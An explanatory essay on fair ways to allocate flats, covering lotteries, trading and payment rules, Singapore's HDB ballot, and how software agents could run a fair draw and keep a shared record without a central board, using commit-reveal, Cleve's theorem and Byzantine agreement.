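The lottery adds equal treatment, since residents with the same ranking have the same chances of each flat. In *The Domain of RSD Characterization by Efficiency, Symmetry, and Strategy-Proofness*, Ben Zaquen and Holzman (2026) proved that random serial dictatorship is the only procedure that combines equal treatment, strategy-proofness and Pareto-optimal results when there are up to three agents and any number of items, or four agents and four items. For all other numbers of agents and items, with at least two of each, other procedures also qualify. Basteck and Ehlers had already shown this for five or more agents and items.

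Ben Zaquen and Holzman construct the alternatives by looking for sets of rankings where the three conditions allow some flexibility, then adjusting the procedure slightly for those rankings alone. Even adding further conditions, such as non-bossiness, doesn't rule out every alternative in large groups. Ten residents therefore can't claim that fairness and honesty require them to draw an order. But the alternatives were made for a proof and would be much harder to explain at a residents' meeting.

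### Dividing up the chances

Even if a lottery always gives a Pareto-optimal result, it may be possible to improve some agents' chances without worsening anyone else's. In *A new solution to the random assignment problem*, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2001) compared random serial dictatorship with what they called the probabilistic serial rule. In their four-agent example, agents 1 and 2 rank the items a, b, c, d, and agents 3 and 4 rank them b, a, d, c.

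Agent 1's chances under random serial dictatorship depend on its place in the order:

- **First:** it takes a.
- **Second:** it gets a, unless agent 2 picked first. In that case, which has a 1/3 chance, it gets b.
- **Third:** a and b have always gone, so it takes c.
- **Fourth:** it gets c, unless agent 2 picked third and took it. In that case, which also has a 1/3 chance, it gets d.

Under the serial rule, each item is like a cake whose slices are probabilities of receiving that item. All agents eat at the same speed, each from its favorite remaining item, until each has eaten one cake's worth. Agents 1 and 2 share a while agents 3 and 4 share b. When a and b are gone, agents 1 and 2 share c while agents 3 and 4 share d.

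| Agent 1's chance of getting | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship | 5/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 |
| Probabilistic serial rule | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |

Agent 1 is better off under the serial rule however much it values each item. It has a better chance of getting a, the same combined chance of getting a or b, and no risk of getting d. The other three agents gain in the same way. The agents can carry out the rule here by tossing a coin to choose between the assignments (a, c, b, d) and (c, a, d, b).

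Two picking orders show where the waste comes from. The order 1, 2, 3, 4 produces (a, b, d, c), and the order 3, 4, 1, 2 produces (c, d, b, a). Suppose agents 2 and 4 promise before the draw to swap items in both cases. Agent 2 then has an even chance of its first or third choice, instead of its second or fourth. Agent 4 makes the same gain. After the draw, they would never agree to swap, because either swap would help one of them and hurt the other.

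The serial rule also prevents a kind of envy that random serial dictatorship allows. In the mixed rankings from the first section, resident 1 ranks the flats a, b, c; resident 2 ranks them a, c, b; and resident 3 ranks them b, a, c.

| | Random serial dictatorship | Probabilistic serial rule |
|---|---|---|
| Resident 1 | a 1/2, b 1/6, c 1/3 | a 1/2, b 1/4, c 1/4 |
| Resident 2 | a 1/2, c 1/2 | a 1/2, c 1/2 |
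| Resident 3 | b 5/6, c 1/6 | b 3/4, c 1/4 |

Suppose resident 1 values a, b and c at 10, 9 and 0. Under random serial dictatorship, resident 1's own chances are worth 6.5 to them on average, but resident 3's chances would be worth 7.5, so resident 1 envies resident 3. Under the serial rule, resident 1's own chances are worth 7.25 and resident 3's would be worth 6.75, so resident 1 no longer envies resident 3.

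But the serial rule isn't strategy-proof. If resident 3 values b, a and c at 10, 9 and 0, an honest report gives an expected value of 7.5. By claiming to like a best, resident 3 eats some of a while it lasts and then moves on to b. This gives resident 3 a 1/3 chance of a and a 1/2 chance of b, for an expected value of 8.

### What no lottery can combine

Bogomolnaia and Moulin proved that, with four or more agents, no procedure can be strategy-proof, treat equals equally and always avoid wasting chances. For four agents and four items, this follows from the uniqueness result above. A procedure that met all three conditions would have to be random serial dictatorship, which wastes chances in the four-agent example.

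The same reasoning shows that, with three residents, no procedure can be strategy-proof, treat equals equally, always give a Pareto-optimal result and also rule out envy. Random serial dictatorship is the only procedure with the first three properties, and under it resident 1 can envy resident 3's chances. Ben Zaquen and Holzman credit the general result to Nesterov.

They credit Bade with a similar result about joint lies. In the four-agent example, agents 1 and 2 could agree to rank c above b, while agents 3 and 4 agree to rank d above a. Random serial dictatorship would then give all four the same chances as the serial rule. But if agent 1 picks first and agent 2 second, the agreement requires agent 2 to take c while b, which it prefers, is still free, so someone would need to enforce the agreement.

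These results concern procedures that use only rankings, but Lin Zhou proved in 1990 that asking agents how much they value each item doesn't remove the conflict. Suppose resident 1 values flats a, b and c at 10, 9 and 0, and residents 2 and 3 value them at 10, 1 and 0. If the residents choose in a random order, the expected value is 6.33 for resident 1 and 3.67 for each of the others. All three would prefer to give b to resident 1 and toss a coin for a and c, which raises the expected values to 9, 5 and 5. Zhou showed that no strategy-proof procedure that treats agents symmetrically can always find such improvements. *Unambiguous Efficiency of Random Allocations* (2024) includes both the serial rule and random serial dictatorship among the rules that can cause severe losses of efficiency.

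If residents distrust one another, random serial dictatorship seems the better choice, because no one can gain by lying about their preferences, though it allows some waste. The serial rule might be a reasonable choice for software agents whose designers can inspect their reports.

### Trading flats that residents already hold

Residents who already have flats won't join a lottery that could leave them worse off. Lloyd Shapley and Herbert Scarf published a procedure for this situation in 1974 and credited it to David Gale. It is called top trading cycles, and it works as follows:

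1. Each resident points to the holder of the flat they like best, who may be themselves.
2. Anyone who follows the pointing from resident to resident must eventually come back to somebody they have already passed, so there is always at least one cycle.
3. Everyone in a cycle takes the flat they pointed to and leaves.
4. The remaining residents repeat the process with the remaining flats.

Suppose resident 1 ranks three homes a, b, c; resident 2 ranks them b, c, a; and resident 3 ranks them c, a, b. They hold b, c and a respectively, so each has their second choice. No two of them would agree to swap, because one would end up with their last choice. But resident 3 holds resident 1's first choice, resident 2 holds resident 3's, and resident 1 holds resident 2's, so a three-way trade gives everyone their first choice.

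Nobody can end up with a worse flat than they started with, because a resident's own flat stays available to them until they leave the procedure. The procedure is also strategy-proof, meaning that residents can't get a better flat by misreporting their preferences. If a resident misses a flat they wanted, other residents had already traded it among themselves in an earlier cycle, and the resident could not have broken that cycle by reporting different preferences.

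If the three residents rank the flats identically, nobody trades, and whoever starts with flat a keeps it. The dispute then shifts to who should start with which flat. A group without existing claims could hand out the flats at random and then trade. Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez, and independently Donald Knuth, proved that this gives each person the same chance of getting each flat as random serial dictatorship does. Under the mixed rankings, three of the six starting allocations lead to (a, c, b), two lead to (c, a, b), and one leads to (b, a, c). The six picking orders produce these allocations in the same proportions.

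### Paying for the better flat

The residents in the housing-board problem can't pay one another, but an example with payments shows how much they lose from that restriction. Resident 1 values flat a at 10 and flat b at 9, while resident 2 values them at 10 and 0. If resident 2 takes a and pays resident 1 2 in cash, neither envies the other. Resident 1 gets b and the payment, worth 11 in total, whereas having a and making the payment would be worth 8. Resident 2 gets a and makes the payment, which is worth 8, whereas having b and receiving the payment would be worth 2.

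Any payment between 0.5 and 5 would also prevent envy. At each limit, one resident does exactly as well as they would on average from a coin toss for flat a. Payments therefore settle who gets which flat but leave a new dispute about the price, though both residents gain from agreeing on one.

Economists call the problem rent division when flatmates must cover a fixed rent. If the total is 10, resident 2 could pay 7 for a and resident 1 could pay 3 for b, which is the same as each paying 5 and resident 2 giving resident 1 another 2. When agents value items in money and can afford the payments, prices that prevent envy exist for any number of agents. The assignment under such prices also has the highest possible total value. If another assignment had a higher total value, at least one resident would gain from taking their new flat at its price, because the total rent is the same, and would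 therefore envy its current holder.

Payments can help even when everyone ranks the flats the same way. Suppose three residents all value flats a, b and c at 10, 9 and 0. If the holder of a pays 3.67, the holder of b pays 2.67, and the holder of c receives both payments, each resident ends up with about 6.33. Drawing lots would give them the same value on average, but the payments remove the risk, and nobody would prefer another flat with its payment. However, the value a resident places on a flat in money depends on what they can afford, so a rich resident with a mild preference for a may outbid a poor one who needs it badly.

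Payments also give residents a reason to lie. Suppose the two residents in the first example agree to set the payment at the midpoint of the envy-free range, 2.75. If resident 1 claims that b is worth only 1, the range narrows to between 4.5 and 5, and the payment rises to 4.75.

### The Clarke tax

Edward Clarke proposed a remedy for such lies in 1971. Each agent states a value for every alternative, and the alternative with the highest total wins. An agent whose statement changed the result pays a tax equal to what the change cost everyone else.

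Ephrati and Rosenschein proposed the tax in 1991 as a way for automated agents to reach agreement without negotiating. In their illustration, five agents choose among three states of the world. The third state wins, but without agent 2 the first would have beaten it by 12, so agent 2 pays 12. In another example, three agents want to stack blocks in different ways and value each state by how many moves it would save them. They choose a state that is one move away from each agent's goal, and nobody pays.

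For the two residents above, the total value is 19 if resident 2 gets a and 10 if resident 1 does, so resident 2 gets a. Resident 2 pays a tax of 1, the amount resident 1 would have gained from having a instead of b. Resident 1 could get a only by exaggerating how much it values a, and would then pay a tax of 10 for a gain of 1.

The tax has to leave the group. If resident 1 received it, resident 1 could raise it from 1 to 9 by claiming that b is worth only 1. Ephrati and Rosenschein suggest dividing a society of agents into separate voting groups and paying each group's taxes to agents outside it. Agents without a common currency could record the taxes as debts and work them off.

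When agents want the same things, wasting the tax can cancel out the whole value of the flats. Suppose three residents all value flats a, b and c at 10, 9 and 0. Whoever takes a leaves the other two with b and c, worth 9, instead of a and b, worth 19, so they lose 10. Similarly, whoever takes b makes the others lose 9. The taxes are therefore 10, 9 and 0, leaving each resident with a net value of 0. A lottery would have been worth 6.33 to each on average.

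If residents value the flats identically, the tax generally leaves everyone with the value of the worst flat. Ephrati and Rosenschein expect the total tax to fall as groups grow, because one agent rarely changes the result in a large group. That is plausible when the group makes one shared choice, but when flats are scarce, each resident who takes a good one displaces somebody.

Coalitions can also manipulate the tax. Suppose two residents each prefer option a to option b by 1, and a third prefers option b by 10. If the first two both claim to prefer option a by 100, it wins. It would still win if either one's claim were removed, so neither pays any tax.

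### Singapore's housing lottery

About 80% of Singapore's population lives in public housing, much of which the Housing and Development Board (HDB) sells through a lottery. Under HDB's *Administrative Details for June 2026 Build-To-Order (BTO) Exercise* (2026), each household can apply for one flat type in one town. A computer draw then places applicants in a queue of up to twice as many households as there are flats. Households choose in queue order from the flats that are left.

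The queue works like random serial dictatorship, but the draw that produces it treats households unequally. HDB sets aside at least 90% of four-room and larger flats for first-time families and up to 10% for families who have bought before. In "Standard" projects, which have the fewest resale restrictions, HDB reserves 40% of these flats for first-time parents and young married couples and 30% for first-time families who want to live with or near relatives, according to its *Modes of Sale*.

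Some applicants also get several chances in the draw. Young married couples and parents buying for the first time normally get three, other first-time families get two, and everyone else gets one. After two failed applications for Standard flats, a first-time family gets an extra chance for each further Standard application, up to a limit. ERA's *National Day Rally 2026* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the government announced another chance for each Singaporean child aged 18 or under.

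The Ministry of National Development (2022) told Parliament that the computer first draws from households in priority schemes, then from the rest, and randomly assigns queue places to those within the flat supply. Auditors check the draw before and after. Ethnic limits apply throughout. 99.co's *Property jargon of the day ethnic integration policy EIP* gives the limit for Chinese households as 84% of a neighbourhood and 87% of a block. Once a group reaches its limit, a household from that group can't buy there even if its turn has come and flats are empty.

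Having to choose a town before the draw also removes some of the protection that random serial dictatorship gives to honest people. A household can safely pick its favourite flat once it is in the queue, but it may do better by applying elsewhere in the first place. The Straits Times' *Toa Payoh, Tengah flats most popular in Nov BTO launch* reported that the November 2026 exercise drew more than six first-time applicants for each four-room flat in a Toa Payoh project, but fewer than one for each in a Sembawang project. Suppose a household values these flats at 10 and 6. If it has a one-in-six chance of getting a flat in Toa Payoh and is almost certain to get one in Sembawang, applying in Toa Payoh is worth about 1.7 on average, and applying in Sembawang is worth about 6.

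Success rates therefore depend heavily on who applies and where:

- For first-time families seeking three-room or larger flats, the median number of applicants per flat was 0.9 in February 2026, 1.4 in June and 2.6 in November, according to CNA's *First BTO exercise under raised income ceiling set to draw highest number*. For first-time single buyers of two-room flats, it was between 7.3 and 8.2.
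- About nine in ten first-time parents and young married couples received an invitation to book in three exercises from October 2023, the Ministry of National Development reported.
- In July 2025, about six in ten first-time families and two in ten first-time singles who applied to live with or near relatives got a queue number, according to the Ministry of National Development.

According to a table that the government gave Parliament in 2019, 53% of the 21,380 first-time families who obtained flats in the 2017 exercises succeeded on their first attempt, and 5% needed at least five (reproduced in The Online Citizen's *BTO grievances echo years of unanswered parliamentary questions on ballot reform*, 2026). These percentages exclude families who were still trying. In January 2023, the minister said about 2,200 first-time families had failed at least four times, of whom 99% had applied in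 mature estates (The Online Citizen, 2024).

In March 2026, a woman surnamed Chua complained in a widely viewed video that she had failed 13 times. HDB replied that she had applied 11 times, always in two popular areas, and had declined to choose a flat when her last application succeeded. The Online Citizen's *HDB corrects content creator's BTO tally as housing ballot debate reignites* describes both accounts. Chua also said that HDB had cancelled one of her appointments because no four-room flats remained under the Chinese quota. She asked why unsold flats went into a later sale instead of to people still in the queue. HDB answered that all eligible applicants in the original sale get their chance first, and a later sale then gives everyone a chance to apply.

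Long runs of failure don't show that the draw is faulty. An applicant with a one-in-six chance each time has a 16% chance of failing ten times in a row. Members of Parliament have repeatedly asked for a draw that raises an applicant's chances after each failure, and ministers have replied that the real constraint is the supply of flats. They are right that weighting the draw can't create more winners, but it could spread the waiting more evenly, and many of the complaints are about uneven waits.

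HDB also penalises families for declining a flat. According to its *Priority Schemes*, it treats a first-time family that does so as a previous buyer for a year, unless the family had ten or fewer new flats to choose from. Before HDB tightened the rules in October 2023, about 40% of invited applicants didn't book, and the ministry says this share has since halved. The theory of random serial dictatorship usually assumes that any flat is better than none, but a family that can apply again may prefer to wait.

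People also adapt their lives to the priority rules. In the Kyoto Review's *“Romancing” the Ballot*, the anthropologist Joy Xin Yuan Wang describes students who committed to relationships early to leave time for several attempts at the ballot. She worries that giving married couples more chances than engaged ones will push some couples to marry sooner. Under a strategy-proof procedure, people can't gain by misstating their rankings, but they can still change the circumstances that determine their priority.

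### Voting on the procedure

The residents could still vote earlier, on which procedure to use. One procedure applies to everyone, so the choice is easier when the residents are alike. If they haven't seen the flats or drawn an order, and know nothing else that sets them apart, any given procedure offers every resident the same prospects. They should then agree unanimously, unless they differ in how much risk they will accept.

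Agreement becomes harder once residents can predict how they would do under each rule. Suppose three residents each value the three flats at 10, 9 and 0, and must choose between drawing an order at random and picking by length of tenancy. If everyone knows the lengths of tenancy, they can predict that picking by tenancy would give them 10, 9 and 0, while the draw has an expected value of 6.33 for each. The two longest-standing tenants therefore vote for tenancy and outvote the third. If the middle flat were worth only 1, the draw would have an expected value of 3.67 for each and would win 2 to 1.

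Adding more fixed orders brings back the majority cycle. Suppose the residents pick in the order 1-2-3 by tenancy, 3-1-2 by age, and 2-3-1 by household size. If they all have the same rankings, these orders produce the three rotations from the earlier cycle. Voting on the procedures is then the same as voting on those assignments, so each procedure loses to another.

Hiding the order helps, but it may not be enough if residents know one another's rankings. It may fall short, for example, when they vote between random serial dictatorship and the serial rule and expect everyone to report their rankings honestly.

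| Rankings | Result of the vote |
|---|---|
| Three identical rankings | Everyone is indifferent |
| Bogomolnaia and Moulin's four agents | The serial rule wins 4 to 0 |
| Three mixed rankings | A 1–1 tie, with resident 2 indifferent |

In the mixed case, resident 1 prefers the serial rule because it reduces the risk of getting c. Resident 3 prefers random serial dictatorship because it gives a better chance of b. Both can work out which procedure favours their tastes without knowing their place in any order.

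The group could keep random serial dictatorship unless everyone votes to replace it, like the fallback lottery in the previous section. The four agents would then switch to the serial rule, and the three residents with mixed rankings would keep random serial dictatorship. But some residents can foresee which rule would favor them even before they see the flats. A long-standing tenant can hold out for picking by length of tenancy, and a rich resident can hold out for payments.

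A similar conflict would arise if Singapore weighted its draw by past failures. Households that have failed several times would gain at the expense of newcomers, because the number of flats would stay the same. People who haven't yet applied could judge the change more impartially if it covered only future applicants and counted only future failures. Even they might disagree, since someone who already knows they want to live in Toa Payoh can expect to need the extra chances more than someone who would be happy in Sembawang.

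## How can agents carry out a procedure with no board?

Suppose the residents have agreed to pick flats in a random order. In Singapore, HDB would check who may apply, list the flats, run the draw, record each choice and hand over the keys. Agents with no board have to do these five jobs themselves, although any agent might cheat.

| What a board does | What agents can do instead | What can go wrong |
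|---|---|---|
| Fixes who takes part | Sign a list of members | One member enters several copies of itself |
| Fixes the items | Sign a list of flats before the draw | Someone adds or withdraws a flat later |
| Draws lots | Combine secret numbers from every agent | The last agent to reveal its number refuses |
| Records choices | Run a protocol that gives everyone the same record | An agent goes silent or sends conflicting messages |
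| Enforces the result | Take deposits, or exclude cheats from later rounds | A loser refuses to comply anyway |

A digital signature is a code that only its owner can produce but anyone can check, so an agent can't later deny having signed a list. The agents should also agree before the draw on how its result will determine the picking order. Otherwise, they will argue about the rule once they know whom it favours.

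### A lottery with no trusted party

In *Coin Flipping by Telephone*, Blum (1981) imagined a divorced couple, Alice and Bob, who live in different cities and want to toss a coin to decide who gets the car. If Bob calls heads and Alice tosses the coin, he can't check the result she reports. In Blum's solution, Alice chooses a secret number and sends Bob a scrambled version of it. He can't tell from it whether the number is odd or even, so he guesses. Alice then reveals the number, and Bob checks that it matches what she sent.

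Three agents can draw a picking order in a similar way. First they number the six orders:

| Number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking order | 1-2-3 | 1-3-2 | 2-1-3 | 2-3-1 | 3-1-2 | 3-2-1 |

They then follow four steps:

1. Each agent secretly chooses a number from 0 to 5.
2. Each agent commits to its number by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of it. This is a short code that is easy to compute from the number, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from it or find a different number that matches.
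3. Once all three fingerprints are public, the agents reveal their numbers and check them against the fingerprints.
4. They add the numbers and divide by 6. The remainder selects the order.

If the numbers are 4, 1 and 3, the sum is 8 and the remainder is 2, so agent 2 picks first, agent 1 second and agent 3 last.

With only six possible numbers, anyone could compute all six fingerprints and see which one matched. Each agent therefore attaches a long random string to its number before computing the fingerprint, and reveals the string along with the number. It should also attach its name. Otherwise, agent 2 could copy agent 1's fingerprint, wait for agent 1 to reveal, and then reveal the same number and string. The sum of their numbers would always be even, so if agent 3 colluded with agent 2 and chose 0, only orders 0, 2 and 4 could come up.

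If everyone reveals their number, the draw is fair as long as at least one agent chose at random. Suppose agents 1 and 2 conspire to choose numbers that add up to 5. If agent 3 chooses 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, the remainder is 5, 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 respectively. Each order comes up for exactly one of agent 3's numbers, so if agent 3 chooses at random, all six orders are equally likely. The same holds for any other sum, as long as the conspirators fixed their numbers without knowing agent 3's. An agent that chooses at random therefore doesn't have to trust the others to do the same.

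### How the last agent to reveal can spoil the draw

In the example above, agents 1 and 2 reveal 4 and 1. Agent 3 now knows that revealing its 3 would put it last. If it claims its connection has failed, the others have to decide what to do.

They could start again, but then agent 3 gets another chance whenever it dislikes the result. One restart raises its chance of picking first from 1/3 to 5/9, and with unlimited restarts it can keep forcing new attempts until it picks first.

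They could count the missing number as 0. The sum is then 5, which puts agent 3 first. An agent that plans this from the start and commits to 3 can pick first if the other two numbers leave a remainder of 1, 2, 4 or 5, so its chance is 2/3.

The agents could also put a silent agent last and let the other two pick in an order that depends on whether the sum of their numbers is even or odd. This works when everyone ranks the flats identically, because last place is then the worst. But under the mixed rankings from the first section, agent 3 gets its last choice, c, only if the order is 2-1-3. If an even sum means that agent 1 picks before agent 2, agent 3 can commit to an even number and go silent whenever the draw gives 2-1-3. The order then becomes 1-2-3, so agent 3 gets its first choice, b, and agent 2 gets its second choice instead of its first.

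The Ethereum blockchain has this problem. It uses a running random value to select the participants who will add the next blocks of transactions, and each new block changes that value. *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV* (Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg, 2026) explains that someone who controls the last k turns before a selection can skip any combination of them, and so can choose among 2ᵏ random results. If three of ten agents colluded in a similar draw and revealed last, they would have eight results to choose from. Each result has a 30% chance of putting one of the three first, so there is about a 94% chance that at least one result does.

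### Cleve's theorem

Exchanging more messages can reduce this power but can't remove it if half or more of the agents may cheat. *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* (Cleve, 1986) proves this limit for any protocol with a fixed number of rounds, even if the cheats only quit early.

Suppose two agents toss a coin by exchanging messages over r rounds. At every point, each agent needs an answer ready in case the other goes silent. Before the first message, these two answers are independent, so in a fair toss they match only half the time, but by the end they have to match. Some message must therefore make a match more likely, and an agent that dislikes the answer it expects can quit at that point. Cleve showed that if honest agents always end with the same result, at least one agent can shift the probability of heads by 1/(8r + 2) or more, which is about 1.2 percentage points for ten rounds.

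Keeping the shift below a tenth of a percentage point would take at least 125 rounds, and probably many more. In the protocol that Cleve describes, the agents toss r coins and the majority decides. A cheat can spoil only one toss, which changes the majority with probability about 1/√r, so this protocol would need roughly a million rounds.

Drawing an order for two agents is the same as tossing a coin, so two agents can't have a perfectly fair draw without outside help. With three agents, the theorem applies only if two of them collude. Cleve notes that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, protocols with negligible bias exist when fewer than half the agents cheat.

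Three agents can get this protection by splitting each number into two shares. Agent 3 could split its 3 into 5 and 4, which add up to 9 and leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 6, and give the 5 to agent 1 and the 4 to agent 2. Neither share alone reveals anything about the number. If agent 3 goes silent, the other two add their shares and finish the draw. Agent 3 should publish a fingerprint of each share in advance so that nobody can lie about a share later. Agents 1 and 2 could still collude to learn agent 3's number early, as one would expect from Cleve's theorem.

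### Remedies and their costs

Agents can also post a bond, as described in *Cryptocurrency Smart Contracts for Distributed Consensus of Public Randomness* (2019), which they forfeit if they refuse to reveal. The bond has to be worth more than the agent could gain by refusing, which is hard to arrange for agents that have little money or want the flat very badly. Honest agents whose connections fail also lose their bond. For Ethereum, Alpturer and colleagues calculate penalties for skipping late turns that would make honesty the best strategy, or very close to it.

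Another remedy is to randomise who reveals last. In Lee and Gee (2025), *Commit-Reveal²*, each agent publishes a fingerprint of a fingerprint of its secret. The agents first reveal the inner fingerprints, which together determine the order in which they reveal the secrets. One agent must still reveal last, but a lone cheat among ten agents gets that position only about a tenth of the time. Three agents can run the draw for about $4.46 in Ethereum fees if they do most of the work off the blockchain. At the same prices, ten agents would pay about $7, or about $100 if they did everything on the blockchain. Lee and Gee leave a rigorous security proof to future work.

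Agents can also make a refusal pointless by locking each number in a puzzle that takes, say, an hour of computing to open. If agent 3 refuses to reveal its number, the others open the puzzle and use the number anyway. *RANDGENER* (2023) points out that the agent holding back its number still learns the result before the others do. For a picking order this is a small advantage, since the result can no longer change.

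The delay has to be long, because a cheat may have faster hardware. *Economic Security of VDF-Based Randomness Beacons* (Shang and Chen, 2026) studies draws that rely on slow computations and concludes that delays of a few seconds are often unsafe. Suppose, in a simple version of the paper's model, that a cheat would gain $10 by knowing the result early and can rent a machine twice as fast as everyone else's for one cent a second. The attack is unprofitable only if the standard computation takes more than about 33 minutes. Residents would have to wait longer for the draw if the flats were more valuable.

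### Agreeing on one record

So far, the agents have had a board where they can publish messages for everyone to see. Without one, they may have to send messages to one another. An agent could then tell one neighbour that it has taken flat a and another that it has taken flat b.

Computer scientists call the task of settling on one record distributed consensus. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists the three standard requirements: every working agent eventually decides (termination), no two working agents decide differently (agreement), and the decision is one that a working agent proposed (validity).

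Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, proved that if f agents may be faulty in any way, including lying, agreement requires at least 3f + 1 agents. Three agents therefore can't cope with one liar. Suppose agent 1 picks first and has to tell the others what it took. Agent 2 hears "I took a" from agent 1, but agent 3 reports hearing "I took b". There are two possible explanations:

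- Agent 1 is honest and agent 3 is lying. Agent 2 should then record a.
- Agent 1 told the two of them different things, and agent 3 is honest.

Agent 2 receives the same messages in both cases, so it has to record a in both. But in the second case, agent 3 can reason the same way and record b. The two honest agents then have different records, and each may try to take a flat that the other thinks is gone.

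Randomness helps only partly. *On the Improbability of Reaching Byzantine Agreements* (Graham and Yao, 1989) shows that three agents, one of them a powerful liar, have at most about a 62% chance of agreeing. Adding a fourth agent solves the problem, because the three who hear from the picker can compare what they heard and go with the majority. Ten agents can tolerate three liars.

The bound depends on Lamport and colleagues' assumptions that messages always arrive, that the receiver knows who sent each one, and that agents can tell when a message is missing. They also assume that an agent can misreport what another agent told it. Digital signatures prevent this, since agent 2 could show agent 3 the signed message "I took a" and expose the contradiction. With unforgeable signatures, honest agents can agree no matter how many liars there are.

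Silent agents are harder to deal with than lying ones if nobody knows how long a message should take. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proved that no deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision if even one agent may stop without warning. The proof assumes that messages can take any length of time and that the agents have no shared clock, so they can't distinguish a stopped agent from a slow one.

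The proof first shows that some starting position leaves either decision possible. It then shows that, whichever message is due next, the network can deliver it, possibly after other messages, and still leave both decisions possible. An unlucky sequence of delays could therefore postpone the decision forever. Fischer and colleagues don't claim that this would usually happen, and they mention two ways to avoid the problem. One is to assume some limit on delays, and the other is to use randomness and accept a protocol that finishes with probability 1 instead of with certainty.

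The residents could set a deadline for each pick, but a good one may be hard to choose. When Ruan and colleagues gave three language models competition maths problems, the fastest took about 6 seconds per round and the slowest about 371. A one-minute deadline would have treated the slowest model as dead while it was still working. With a ten-minute deadline, ten agents could wait up to 100 minutes for their flats.

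The blog post *Multi-agentic Software Development is a Distributed Systems Problem* (kirancodes.me) argues that more intelligent agents wouldn't avoid these limits, because the theorems make no assumption about intelligence. That is right, but designers can often change the assumptions that the theorems do make. For example, the post suggests giving agents a tool to check whether the others are still running, which can make consensus possible again.

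None of these limits depends on conflicting interests. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) studies agents that have no preference about which value they agree on, and the honest generals in the original problem only want to follow the same plan. When residents all want flat a, they face these limits as well as the dispute over who gets it. A consensus protocol can make everyone record that agent 1 has flat a, but it gives the others no reason to accept that allocation.

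### How much do the agents need to say?

Picking in turn takes very little communication. Ten agents can make 10! different sequences of choices, so log₂(10!), or about 22 bits, is enough to record any of them, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.

If the agents instead send their full rankings and compute the result, each sends one of 10! possible rankings, which takes about 22 bits per agent, or 218 in all. The extra information covers choices that never arise, such as which flat the first picker would have wanted if its favourite had already been taken.

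Both figures are tiny. A single fingerprint usually has 256 bits, more than all ten rankings together. The difference in time may matter more. The agents can all send their rankings at once, but if they pick in turn, the last must wait for the other nine. If they send rankings, they should draw the order first. Otherwise, the last agent to reveal its number in the draw could work out which flat it would get.

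Protecting the record against liars takes far more communication than sending the choices. In the method of Lamport and colleagues for unsigned messages, each agent repeats what it heard to the others, who repeat it again. With ten agents and up to three liars, recording one choice takes four rounds and 3,609 messages (9 + 72 + 504 + 3,024). Later methods need fewer messages, but Anand and Pappas note that exact agreement with up to f liars needs at least f + 1 rounds, or four rounds for three liars.

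### Claiming flats without an order

The agents could skip the draw and all claim flats at the same time. In each round, every agent without a flat claims the one it likes best among those left. If several agents claim the same flat, one of them wins it and the rest try again in the next round.

With identical rankings, everyone claims the same flat, so each round has one winner. Ten agents need ten rounds and make 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 claims, of which 45 fail. Under impartial culture, claiming is much faster because agents with different favourites can all win in the same round. The average number of rounds for n agents is then 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, or about 2.9 for ten agents.

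Each contested claim needs a tie-breaker. If the agents draw lots every time, ten agents with identical rankings need nine separate draws, and someone could spoil any of them. If the first claim to arrive wins, the fastest agent gets the best flat, the second fastest gets the next, and so on. This is a serial dictatorship in order of speed, which rewards whoever has the best hardware or connection.

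Agents can also use a rule under which nobody wins a contested flat, and hold back at random to avoid collisions. If m agents remain and each claims with probability 1/m, the chance that exactly one claims is a little over a third when m is large. Ten agents with identical rankings would need about 23 rounds on average to assign all the flats. However, an agent that claims in every round wins as soon as all the others hold back, so every agent has a reason to claim more often than it should. If two agents claim the same flat every round, neither ever gets it.

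As in the naive Boston procedure, agents can also gain by claiming a flat other than their favourite.

### Copied identities

All these procedures count agents, and software agents are easy to copy. Suppose nine honest agents are in a draw with an operator who should have one place but enters ten copies of its agent. The operator's chance of picking first rises from 10% to 10/19, or about 53%. In a majority vote, the ten copies outvote the other nine agents.

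Fewer copies are enough to undermine the other protections. Without signatures, nine honest agents can be sure of agreeing on a record only if there are at most four liars. Five liars would bring the total to 14 agents, but the 3f + 1 bound requires 16 to tolerate five liars. With nine copies, the operator controls half the agents, and Cleve's theorem rules out a fair draw.

Ethereum deals with this by requiring a deposit of at least 32 ether for each participant, which would have cost about $100,000 at the average price in late 2024. Splitting a deposit among many names gives no advantage, because influence depends on the total amount. This protects the system against easily made copies but gives rich participants more influence than poor ones. In a draw for flats, richer applicants would be able to buy a better chance of winning.

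The residents could instead allow one agent per person or per lease. This keeps the draw equal, but someone has to check the documents, and that person can exclude people or let in friends. A small group whose members know one another can do the checking together. A large group of software agents, created by operators who have never met, would probably need an outside register, which would restore part of the board's role.

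### What if a loser refuses to comply?

A fair draw and a perfect record don't force anyone to move into flat c. Blum relied on a judge to enforce the result. If Alice or Bob dislikes the result and stops, the other takes the signed messages to court, and the judge makes the one who stopped finish the procedure. The judge's work is so mechanical that Blum suggests a computer could do it, but Alice and Bob still need a court that both have to obey.

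Deposits can replace some of this authority. Suppose three residents each value flats a, b and c at 10, 9 and 0. Whoever gets c could gain up to 10 by occupying a, so the deposit must be worth more than 10 to deter them. Since nobody knows beforehand who will get c, all three have to pay, and the group ties up more than 30 to protect flats worth 19 in total. If the others share a forfeited deposit, they have a reason to accuse the loser falsely, so the money should go to someone outside the group.

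A group that shares things repeatedly can threaten to exclude cheats from later rounds. In the same example, taking part in another fair draw is worth 6.33 on average. If another round follows each one with probability p, the future draws are worth 6.33 × p/(1 − p) in total. This exceeds 10, the most a cheat could gain now, if p is above about 61%. The threat is therefore weak when people choose a flat once in ten years, but may work well when agents share computing time every hour. It also fails if an excluded agent can return under a new name.

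Digital items make enforcement easier, because a program can give each agent access only to what the record assigns it. An agent that loses the draw for a fast processor cannot use it. But somebody has to run the processor, and whoever can change the program or switch it off has the power that the board would have had.

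## How well do today's AI agents agree and share?

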